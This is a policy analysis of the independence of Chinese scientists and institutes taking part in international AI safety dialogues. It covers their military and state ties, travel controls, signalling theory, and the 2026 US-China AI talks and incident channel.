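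SAIRI also works with a Ministry of Public Security research institute that deals with technical surveillance and digital forensics. In 2023 SAIRI helped develop an AI system for shooting training. In 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under American sanctions over Xinjiang. Lu also has a personal tie to the defence industry, having come from a defence company to run SAIRI.

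Zhejiang's provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba, and gave it $1.25 billion between 2021 and 2023. The lab works with CETC and has partnerships with six PLA institutes. These ties give a foreign university strong grounds to investigate a proposed project with the lab before agreeing to it.

The study is less convincing about what particular papers contributed to repression. Many of its examples are techniques that could be useful for surveillance, such as following several moving objects in a video, but are also useful in sport, traffic management and biology. The study accepts that the danger comes from the partner's position in the security system, not from the papers' stated aims. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but it does not show that the police used any given result.

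In promotional material for the study, the Human Rights Foundation says the collaborations "risk enabling" human rights abuses, while a Strategy Risks press release quoted by Fox News says they "facilitated" such abuses. The published examples support the weaker claim much better.

### The charge against ethics institutes

The study found only two ethics centres, out of about 30, that had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025: the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to NTD, the study also credited New York's AI Now Institute with doing so in 2019. It criticised others for silence, including Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, whose universities continued to work with Chinese institutions. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation told Fox News that financial incentives and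 ties often stopped people from speaking.

The count depends on what qualifies as a condemnation. A centre may publish research on facial recognition in Xinjiang without issuing a statement in its own name, or may have a policy against such statements. One of the bodies named for its silence, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is mainly a technical laboratory. Gladstein's explanation requires evidence that a centre avoided the subject because of its Chinese funding or partners, and the number of silent institutes is not evidence of that.

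His complaint raises a fair question about the scope of AI safety dialogues. The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not mass surveillance, so signing them did not mean taking a position on surveillance in Xinjiang. Organisers may have left surveillance out because Chinese participants could not safely criticise it, or because the meeting was about risks to everyone from future systems.

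### Two Shanghai institutes with similar names

SAIRI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are different organisations.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Common abbreviations | SHLAB, SAIL | SAIRI |
| Head | Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and JD.com | Lu Jun, of the defence group CETC |
| Member of CnAISDA | Yes | No |
| IDAIS meeting in July 2025 | Local partner | Not a partner |
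| Police and defence ties | One vice-chair of Zhou's standards group is from a police research institute | Work with a police research institute; contracts with two sanctioned surveillance companies |

An English-speaking reader could easily mix them up. A critic who did so would wrongly conclude, with a published source for each claim, that a defence scientist ran the host of the Shanghai dialogue and that the host had helped build a shooting trainer.

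The study itself may have made the reverse mistake. According to NTD and The Spectator, it credits SAIRI with helping American universities develop AlphaTracker, a tool for following animals on video that the study says could also monitor people in crowds. But *AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among its authors' institutions, not SAIRI. The study may have confused the two Shanghai bodies, or it may have counted the university's researchers as SAIRI's because the university founded SAIRI.

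The study raises similar doubts when it credits SAIRI with taking part in 2021 in QDTrack, a system for tracking objects through a video. *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the method in June 2020. It lists authors from Zhejiang University, three American universities and ETH Zürich, but none from a Shanghai institution. A later version could have added one, so this example gives weaker grounds for doubt than AlphaTracker. Zhejiang University helped to found Zhejiang Lab, but the two are separate institutions.

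If the researchers matched institutions by similar English names, some of the papers they counted as SAIRI's may belong to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Anyone with the full list of papers could check this by comparing the institutions' Chinese names. The evidence about Lu Jun, the police research institute and the surveillance contracts does not depend on the count.

Correcting the AlphaTracker error moves one of the study's examples from SAIRI to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue. The example is weak because the paper is about neuroscience and animal behaviour, but a proper search for the laboratory's surveillance ties would have to include it.

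## What the ties show about independence

For each of the six cases with public evidence, the table gives the closest tie and, in brackets, its rung on the ladder of ties.

| Case | Closest tie | Who documents it | Strength of the evidence | Institutional or personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | On the Entity List for alleged defence work (4) | US Commerce Department | The listing is certain; no published evidence of the work | Institutional |
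| Zhipu AI | On the Entity List for advancing military modernisation (4) | US Commerce Department | The listing is certain; no published evidence of the work | Institutional, but close to personal for the chief executive |
| IDAIS signatories at Tsinghua | Employer runs defence laboratories (3) | ASPI, from Chinese sources; US House staff | Strong for the university; nothing on the professors' own work there | Institutional |
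| Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue | Retired PLA officers, staff of PLA universities, and a researcher at a think tank affiliated with state security (6, or close to it) | Mainly CISS itself | Strong | Mostly personal |
| Xue Lan and Zeng Yi | Government advisory posts (2) | Mainly their own institutions | Strong | Personal, civilian |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State backing (1); its director chairs a standards group with a police researcher (2) | MERICS; AI Safety in China | Fair, but the authors had little reason to look for military work | Both, civilian |

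Participants in all six cases depend on the Party-state for money, permission to operate, or both. The security dialogue is the only case with public evidence that participants had themselves served in the PLA or worked at its universities, and CISS published most of that evidence. The most serious accusations against institutions, those against BAAI and Zhipu, are the hardest for outsiders to check. Critics who rely on public evidence will therefore find it easiest to attack the people who have disclosed the most. For example, they could cite a retired colonel's former rank, which CISS published, but not a weapons contract that a laboratory had kept secret.

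The ladder ranks people by how close they are to the army and the security services, not by how much pressure the authorities can put on them. The founder of a private AI company with no state post or military customer ranks at the bottom or not at all, yet some founders now need official approval to leave the country. Independence is easier to judge in four parts: freedom to choose a topic, to disagree with policy in public, to decline work for the state, and to travel and speak abroad.

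### Choosing a topic

The Party-state can influence research topics through appointments and money. University presidents work under Party committees, and BAAI told the scholars it funded to avoid the topics on an unpublished list. FDD testified to the Senate that most Western universities are largely independent of the state and the army, while Chinese universities belong to a national innovation system that the Party ultimately directs.

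Officials have other means of influence in private companies. *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes three links between the Party-state and TikTok's sister companies in China: a shareholding, a board seat and an internal Party organisation. State bodies have taken similar "special management shares" in many companies that hold large amounts of data. Such a share can give the state more power than its size suggests, which is a reason to ask what rights came with the Beijing fund's 1.49 per cent of Zhipu.

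Officials could therefore steer scientists towards a subject, but they do not seem to have steered them towards catastrophic risk. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) found that prominent Chinese scientists and policy advisers began discussing this risk publicly around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He and his co-authors said the default outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. This appears to be the paper Huang Tiejun of BAAI worked on, so it should count as one piece of evidence.

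Senior Party leaders were already calling for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and sovereign control. In October 2023, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2024, the Party leadership asked for a system to oversee AI safety.

Gao is the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in a study session on AI. A September 2021 document from the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue chaired, had also included the phrase about human control. The people who raised the concern early were close to the state, but they raised it about two years before Xi did, so the leadership probably didn't give them the subject.

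They may have had other motives. Logogram finds it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and they have contributed little. Money may be another motive. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who has warned for years about unreliable AI, is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells products for protecting AI systems. Western scientists can have both motives too.

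### Disagreeing in public

According to Logogram, experienced Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instructions. But they have "considerable leeway" to comment on their own fields before the leadership settles on a policy. If so, outsiders should see these experts disagree openly about a question until the leadership settles it, and rarely afterward.

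At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for urgently shifting research towards safety. All three held senior posts at state-backed institutions, but they were evidently not delivering one agreed message.

Zhang Bo differs from both camps. He has often said that machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey human control, and that people must give them some freedom and initiative. He means this as a technical point, but it fits awkwardly with Xi's principle that AI should always remain under human control. In 2022 he dismissed the danger that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Two years later RealAI's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, one of which concerns AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction.

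Criticism of decisions the leadership has already made is much harder to find. Xue told the audience at the Capitol that Chinese regulation had weaknesses but did not name any. The closest thing to dissent is support for slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and catching up with the United States remains a top priority. Huang went against that priority when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as did Zeng and Zhipu's chief executive when they backed a ban on superintelligence. Neither text singled out a Chinese project, which made both easier to sign.

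Warnings made before July 2024 are better evidence of independent judgement, because professors who have called for more safety work since then have had the protection of agreeing with the Party leadership. Huang co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021, and Yao mentioned safety in talks from about 2020, so the evidence of independence is stronger for them than for Zhou, whose public interest in the subject is more recent. Early concern is a poor guide to later work, though, as Zhou's laboratory has done far more safety research than Huang's.

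### Subjects they avoid

The participants say little in public about mass surveillance, political censorship or the PLA's own use of AI. At the Brookings event in January 2025, the Chinese panellists added nothing when a journalist asked about military AI. Xue described Chinese rules on online information without mentioning censorship. The red lines that scientists signed in Beijing do not cover surveillance.

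Chinese law gives Chinese participants reasons for caution. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a Swedish brief on China's intelligence law, describes rules that make spreading fabricated or distorted facts that could harm state security an offence related to espionage. Chinese spokespeople and media have used the phrase "fabricating or distorting facts" to describe foreign accounts of China's territorial claims and human rights abuses. A newer category of "work secrets" covers information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A scientist who described a PLA project at a meeting abroad might not know until afterwards whether he had broken the law.

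Military AI itself is not a forbidden subject. Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan scholar in the Brookings dialogue, has criticised American military AI in print and urged China to strengthen its own. Public discussion therefore seems acceptable when it criticises American forces or calls for stronger Chinese ones. There is no comparable example of a participant publicly criticising a PLA programme.

The omission of surveillance from the joint red lines is weak evidence about the Chinese signatories in particular, because Western scientists signed the same text. The Strategy Risks study also found that very few ethics centres had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI. The panellists' silence on the PLA is stronger evidence, because a journalist had asked them directly and an American colleague had already answered.

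### Declining work for the state

Chinese AI companies cannot refuse to help with censorship if they want to sell their models at home. A company must file any model with the country's internet regulator before launching it in China, and the model has to meet the regulator's standards. In 2025 China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, examined a standard the regulator had issued that March. The standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

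Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's domestic safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standard. So did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers. China Media Project concluded that the Party's political goals impose "serious constraints" on Chinese companies and scientists, though it supported dialogue on catastrophic risks.

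It also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model named none and instead described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised the government's work. These answers reflect what a company does to operate in China and reveal little about whether Zhipu's chief executive means his warnings. But they are a good reason for foreigners to ask a Chinese company which risks it includes when it promises "safe" AI.

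The best-known legal duty to help the state is in Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies seek that help. Analysts disagree about how far these duties extend and whether the law changed much.

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) reads the law broadly and finds no provision that lets people refuse to help. The authorities can detain anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, but the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. Narrower readings rely on the words "according to law" in Article 7 and on the conditions in Article 14. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* notes that agencies may use Article 14 only while acting within their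 proper authority. It also translates the key verb as "request", where Tanner has "demand". Readers who trust Chinese courts to enforce those limits will find the law less alarming.

A similar dispute concerns the drafting. The May 2017 draft named companies and social groups among the bodies that had to help, but the final text uses only the word "organisations". Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law, while Carlsson thinks they deliberately shortened the wording to cover every kind of organisation.

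More importantly for the dialogues, Carlsson argues that the law confirmed an existing practice and made little difference to Chinese citizens. In her view, the Party-state's power over them would make it just as hard to refuse without the law. The authorities can also put pressure on people abroad through their relatives or property in China. If she is right, a lawyer's narrow reading of Article 7 gives a professor very little protection.

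The law's text is mainly about collecting information. An intelligence officer could cite it when asking Yao whom he had met in London, but it would be an odd basis for telling him what to say about deceptive AI. There is no documented case of the authorities using the law against a participant in the dialogues, or of a participant refusing a request from the army. The authorities and the participant would probably both keep such a case quiet, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

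### Travelling and speaking abroad

The controls on travel have tightened quickly since 2025, and they now reach people with no state post.

| Date | Measure | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| For years | Restrictions on foreign travel | Prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists, executives of state companies |
| By early 2025 | Instructions to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip is essential | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers |
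| By May 2026 | Official approval before travelling abroad | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking rules on exports or technology transfer | Any Chinese citizen who breaks them |
| Late September 2026 | Official approval even for short trips | Close relatives of certain AI and chip executives |

*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report on the 2025 instructions. The authorities feared that experts would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. Anyone who still went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the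 US* adds that officials issued the instructions in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province but did not ban travel outright.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025, though it is unclear whether he did so because of the instructions. Chinese experts launched CnAISDA, with government support, alongside the summit. Foreigners in Paris could therefore meet the state-approved network but not the head of China's best-known AI start-up.

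The 2026 approval requirement went further. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, officials select people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September that some spouses and children now needed approval too. A scientist who might risk his own career by speaking freely could hesitate if his daughter's travel were also at stake. All these reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions about the 2026 measures.

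The exit rules, by contrast, are public. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation and that its official aims include protecting travellers' lawful rights. The regulation gives officials discretion to stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export or technology rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). It sets no maximum length for this kind of ban. Officials normally have to give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, but they need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security.

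Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that authorities could define security activities vaguely and easily change the definition. He added that outsiders would understand the rules only after seeing cases. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the provision more narrowly, saying that it requires an actual violation and that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer.

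Even if the lawyers are right, many AI scientists would gain little. The approval lists that Bloomberg described are based on a person's importance, so they seem to operate separately from the exit rules, and a scientist who has broken no law may still have to ask permission.

The dialogues have continued despite these controls. The CISS team met American counterparts in Munich and Dubai in 2025, and Tsinghua scientists signed the declaration from the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London. The controls are reportedly meant to stop technology leaks, so a professor who wants to warn foreigners about losing control of AI may easily get permission.

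But if officials can refuse a trip, foreigners meet only the Chinese experts whom officials let travel, and may never learn who was missing. Organisers also ask participants not to reveal who said what, but someone who has to brief officials on his contacts under the reporting rule may be unable to keep that promise. Organisers could reduce both problems by holding some meetings in China, as IDAIS has done, or by letting people join by video, although neither would make it safe to criticise the government.

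### The comparison with American participants

Defenders of the Chinese participants point out that American participants also have military ties, such as OpenAI's Pentagon contract, some Berkeley academics' Navy grants, and a Brookings dialogue moderator's job at the Pentagon's university.

American universities also have ties to organisations on US government lists. FDD cites government data showing that these universities reported about $213 million in transactions with organisations on the Entity List and about $184 million with institutions on the Section 1286 list. FDD cautions that these figures do not necessarily imply wrongdoing. Critics who accept that caution for American universities should be willing to apply it to individual Chinese professors whose employers have defence laboratories.

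The comparison is a sound reply to the claim that military money discredits a warning. An engineer in California or Beijing can take a defence grant and still believe that AI might escape human control. He may even have learned how such systems fail through his defence work.

Chinese participants may still be less free than American ones to refuse government demands. Tanner notes that American companies and foundations have gone to federal court to challenge intelligence requests, including National Security Letters, which the FBI can use to demand records without a judge's approval. The Chinese intelligence law sets out no procedure for suing over an improper demand and allows complaints only to the agency that made it. An American company can lose such a case, and a company that needs Pentagon contracts may prefer not to sue, but American companies can fight the government openly and stay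 in business.

The same difference applies to travel. Americans with security clearances also have to report foreign trips, but they accept that condition when they take the clearance and can give up the clearance by changing jobs. Chinese officials decide whom to add to their list. A Tsinghua professor with no defence grant might need permission to attend a meeting that a Berkeley professor with a Navy grant could attend without asking the government.

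American participants face other pressures. An executive may avoid criticising a customer or a product his company is about to sell, and a think tank scholar may hope for a government job. These pressures are good reasons to ask what an American speaker has left out, but they give the government much less power over him than being able to refuse him an exit permit would.

The evidence is also more complete for the American participants. OpenAI's contract has a published value, and congressional staff could add up the Berkeley academics' federal grants, but no similar public figure exists for any defence work by BAAI or Zhipu. A count of known military contracts could therefore make the American participants look more compromised than the Chinese ones only because the United States publishes more of its contracts.

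## Whether the participants' statements show what the Chinese state intends

A complete public record of a Chinese scientist's grants and contracts would help outsiders judge how freely he speaks, but it would not show what Beijing will do. When Andrew Yao signs a call for red lines, some supporters of cooperation treat his signature as a sign that China would accept limits on AI. Some critics treat his employer as a reason to ignore the text. Both groups are drawing conclusions about the Chinese leadership, which did not sign the document.

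### Independent experts and official messages

The more freely an expert speaks, the less his statements reveal about what the government intends. A scripted expert delivers an official message, which may or may not be sincere, so critics who call the scientists mouthpieces still have to explain why the state would arrange warnings it does not mean. Supporters contradict themselves if they defend a scientist's independence and later quote him as proof of what the Chinese state is willing to do. They can resolve this by arguing that the scientists are independent but influential, and that policy tends to follow their views after a few years, but that claim needs its own evidence.

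Most of the participants probably choose their own words within limits that officials set. A public warning from such a participant shows at least that the leadership tolerates discussion of the subject, but a government can tolerate a professor's opinion for years without acting on it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists have studied the same problem in diplomacy, where governments often have reasons to misstate their intentions. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning both sides understand by convention, such as a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think is hard to fake because it depends on the government's real abilities or aims. Jervis warned that governments can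 learn which indices others watch and manipulate those too.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can make a statement believable. It can sink costs, by spending money or giving something up at the start, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands, by making a public promise that would be embarrassing or politically dangerous to break. Fearon had argued earlier that democracies can tie their hands more easily because voters can punish a leader who backs down. If he is right, foreigners should give more weight to what Beijing spends or gives up than to what it promises.

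Statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker are called cheap talk. They can still be informative if both sides want the same result. Neither the United States nor China gains from a war that starts because one side mistakes a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, so each has reason to be honest about how to prevent one. Their interests conflict over slowing AI development, because each would benefit if the other slowed down alone. Chinese statements about crisis communication therefore deserve more trust than Chinese statements about slowing AI development, and the same is true of American statements.

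Scientists can also put themselves at risk by speaking. When Huang Tiejun of BAAI signed the 2023 letter asking developers to pause, he went against a national priority, which is a reason to think he meant it. But the risk fell on him rather than on the leadership, so his signature is weak evidence of what the leadership intends.

Specialists on China also sort statements by who issues them. Michael Swaine, who has written many studies of Chinese foreign policy statements, treats leaders' speeches, ministry statements and formal editorials in the Party newspaper People's Daily as authoritative. He treats articles by named scholars as non-authoritative, even when they appear in a state newspaper. On this scale, a Central Committee decision ranks far above an IDAIS statement.

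A signal's authority is separate from how much the sender gives up to send it. Xi Jinping's speeches have the highest authority, but he gives up little by making a speech that promises nothing specific. A small city office that closed a profitable data centre for safety reasons would give up a lot, but its decision would have very little authority.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders would accept binding limits on advanced AI. A prominent Chinese expert then calls for red lines. The analyst thinks such a call was 80 per cent likely if the leaders would accept limits and 60 per cent likely if they would not, since scientists have their own reasons for worrying.

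By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance that the leaders would accept limits rises from 20 to 25 per cent once the expert speaks. The chance that they would accept limits and he speaks is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The chance that they would not and he speaks anyway is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The total chance that he speaks is 0.16 + 0.48, or 0.64, and 0.16 divided by 0.64 is 0.25.

Suppose the analyst instead sees a costly official act, such as a law that makes Chinese developers withhold models that fail a safety test. She puts the chance of such an act at 50 per cent if the leaders would accept binding limits and 10 per cent if they would not. By the same calculation, her estimate that they would accept binding limits rises to about 56 per cent.

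| What the analyst observes | Chance if leaders would accept limits | Chance if they would not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert calls for red lines | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| No expert does | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
| A costly official act | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |
| No such act | 0.5 | 0.9 | 12% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result depends on the ratio between the two chances. The ratio is four to three for the expert's call, so the estimate barely changes. It is five to one for the official act, so the estimate changes more.

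The expert's independence matters because it affects the same ratio. A scientist who would speak out whatever the leaders thought has a ratio of one, so his call leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. A scripted scientist also has a ratio of one if the state would order the same speech whether or not it meant it. His words are evidence of the leaders' intentions only if they would be less willing to stage the speech when they did not mean it.

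More signatures do not necessarily add much evidence. Five independent calls for red lines, each with a ratio of four to three, would raise the estimate to about 51 per cent. Five signatures on one statement, from colleagues who have discussed it for two days, are much closer to a single call as evidence. The same applies to separate statements from the small, overlapping group at Tsinghua and its partner institutes.

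### The scientists' warnings and the 2024 decision

One argument that the scientists are influential is that their warnings came before both Xi's 2023 call for human control of AI and the Party's July 2024 decision on AI safety oversight. The leadership might have listened because academics fill many of the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. Sheehan adds that Chinese company executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate than American ones.

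In October 2023 Yao and Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper on extreme AI risks that named human extinction as a possible outcome. A few weeks later a Chinese vice minister attended the British summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan did not consider the signature conclusive. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Beijing had long worried about being left out of international rules on AI, so it had a reason to sign even if it was not concerned about those risks.

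The July 2024 decision is better evidence because it has more authority. The Party's Central Committee issued it after the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years that sets economic and social policy. It includes a call for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", can also mean security, the phrase could refer to concerns ranging from political content to an AI system escaping human control.

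Sheehan used the surrounding text to narrow the phrase's meaning. The phrase appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, and a separate section covers AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. An interviewee told China Media Project that no previous policy document at this level had referred to AI safety in that sense.

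The Party's own explanations were less clear. An official guide to the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but none of the risks that IDAIS signatories usually discuss. An article in People's Daily came closer when it called for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

Even so, the scientists may not have caused the change. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and foreign governments began holding AI safety summits a year later, so the leadership had other reasons to take up the subject. Sheehan shows that the warnings came before the decision and that the scientists had access to officials, but he does not trace its wording to any of them.

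### Rules and speeches since the decision

A law that held back Chinese developers would be a stronger test of the state's intentions, because it would put China at some disadvantage in its competition with the United States. China's first rules aimed at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required safety evaluations. According to Sheehan, those evaluations were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that violated citizens' economic or social rights. The 2025 standard, which covers 31 kinds of risk, also puts political content first.

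Two later texts come closer to the scientists' concerns. A national standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and gave more space to loss of control, but the framework is only guidance. The next month, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improve risk monitoring and safety supervision, support AI research, and promote the use of AI. It sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

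Sheehan suggested in 2024 that outsiders watch whether China gave real powers to institutions that test frontier models. He thought a Chinese equivalent of the British or American safety institute would be an even stronger signal. CnAISDA has the government's support and claims to be that equivalent, but it launched without its own staff or budget. Approving a network of existing institutes cost Beijing very little, whereas funding an institute with the power to inspect Chinese models would be sinking costs in Fearon's sense.

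The leadership's language has meanwhile moved closer to the scientists'. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted by MIRI. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. "Loss of control" is much closer to Yao and Huang's concerns than the Party's older term, "controllable" AI. The speech is good evidence that the idea has reached the top of the Party, though Xi did not say what China would give up because of it.

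### The official talks in 2026

Talks between governments are a better guide to state policy than any unofficial dialogue, because officials speak for the state and can commit it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of AI Safety in China, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart these talks, and that Bessent said they could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about four months.

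| Date in 2026 | Event | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Agreement in Beijing to set up an AI dialogue | Trump and Xi |
| September, before Xi's visit | First session, during trade talks in New York | Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as chairs |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Trump and Xi, during Xi's state visit |
| 19 November | Discussion of AI at the summit in Shenzhen | Trump and Xi, with ministers |
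| 27 November | Date set for the next session | No names announced beforehand |

Hiscott and Hendrycks had dated the start of the dialogue to after Xi's visit. But China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had already held a first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, names the chairs. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part in the New York talks, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other of threats.

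All three named participants are economic officials. Technical staff may have sat behind them, but the people in charge were also negotiating over tariffs and rare minerals. That helps with AI because both men can reach their presidents, but it also gives each side a reason to trade promises about AI for concessions elsewhere.

The September agreement is the clearest official text so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. The close match suggests that diplomats negotiated the text line by line, so each government can hold the other to it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two commitments: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

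Neither version defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

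Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond their countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", but does not mention the military. The Chinese foreign ministry also named no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

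Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". The second version would let a commander approve an attack once and leave AI to choose each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

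Keeping a promise of this kind would slow the PLA down, because it would have to wait for a human. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. But a government that planned to break an unwritten, unmonitored promise could make it just as readily as one that planned to keep it. Argumenty i Fakty's *Раскрыты имена чиновников*, a Russian report, lists ministers of foreign affairs, finance and commerce at the summit table but no defence official on either side, although the list may be incomplete.

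Six days later China did agree to a text on military AI, in a joint statement with the Netherlands. According to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*, the two foreign ministers supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations. Chinese diplomats are therefore willing to agree to written statements on military AI, at least when those statements set no specific limits.

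World Journal reported on the Dutch visit before the 27 November session took place. United Daily News said that the two teams had been working out the agenda and who would take part. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a harder test for both governments than the incident channel, because their own companies would bear the cost.

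### What the experts proposed and what the governments accepted

Chinese experts published several proposals around the May summit, before the governments had agreed on anything specific. AI Safety in China, which collected them, cautioned that such views do not reflect official policy but help shape the domestic debate. Comparing the proposals with later events gives some idea of how well the experts' statements predict the state's decisions.

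| Proposal | Who made it | Official result by 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revive official AI talks | Zhao Hai, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, January 2026 | Agreed in May; first session in September |
| Communication on AI incidents | Xiao Qian of CISS and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, May 2026 | Agreed in September, without published thresholds |
| Exchanges on how to evaluate models | Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | Bessent expects them; not in the September text |
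| Red lines on AI in nuclear command | Sun Chenghao of CISS and Cai, May 2026 | A broader understanding on military AI, by Bessent's account |
| Registration of large training runs; a third of research money for safety | IDAIS signatories, March 2024 | Neither is in the September text |

The experts' modest proposals were a good guide to Chinese policy. Xiao called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and asked for narrow steps, one of which the two presidents adopted four months later. CISS reports to government departments, so officials may have taken the idea from her, or she may have known what they were already considering. The difference matters little to a foreigner who only wants to forecast Chinese policy.

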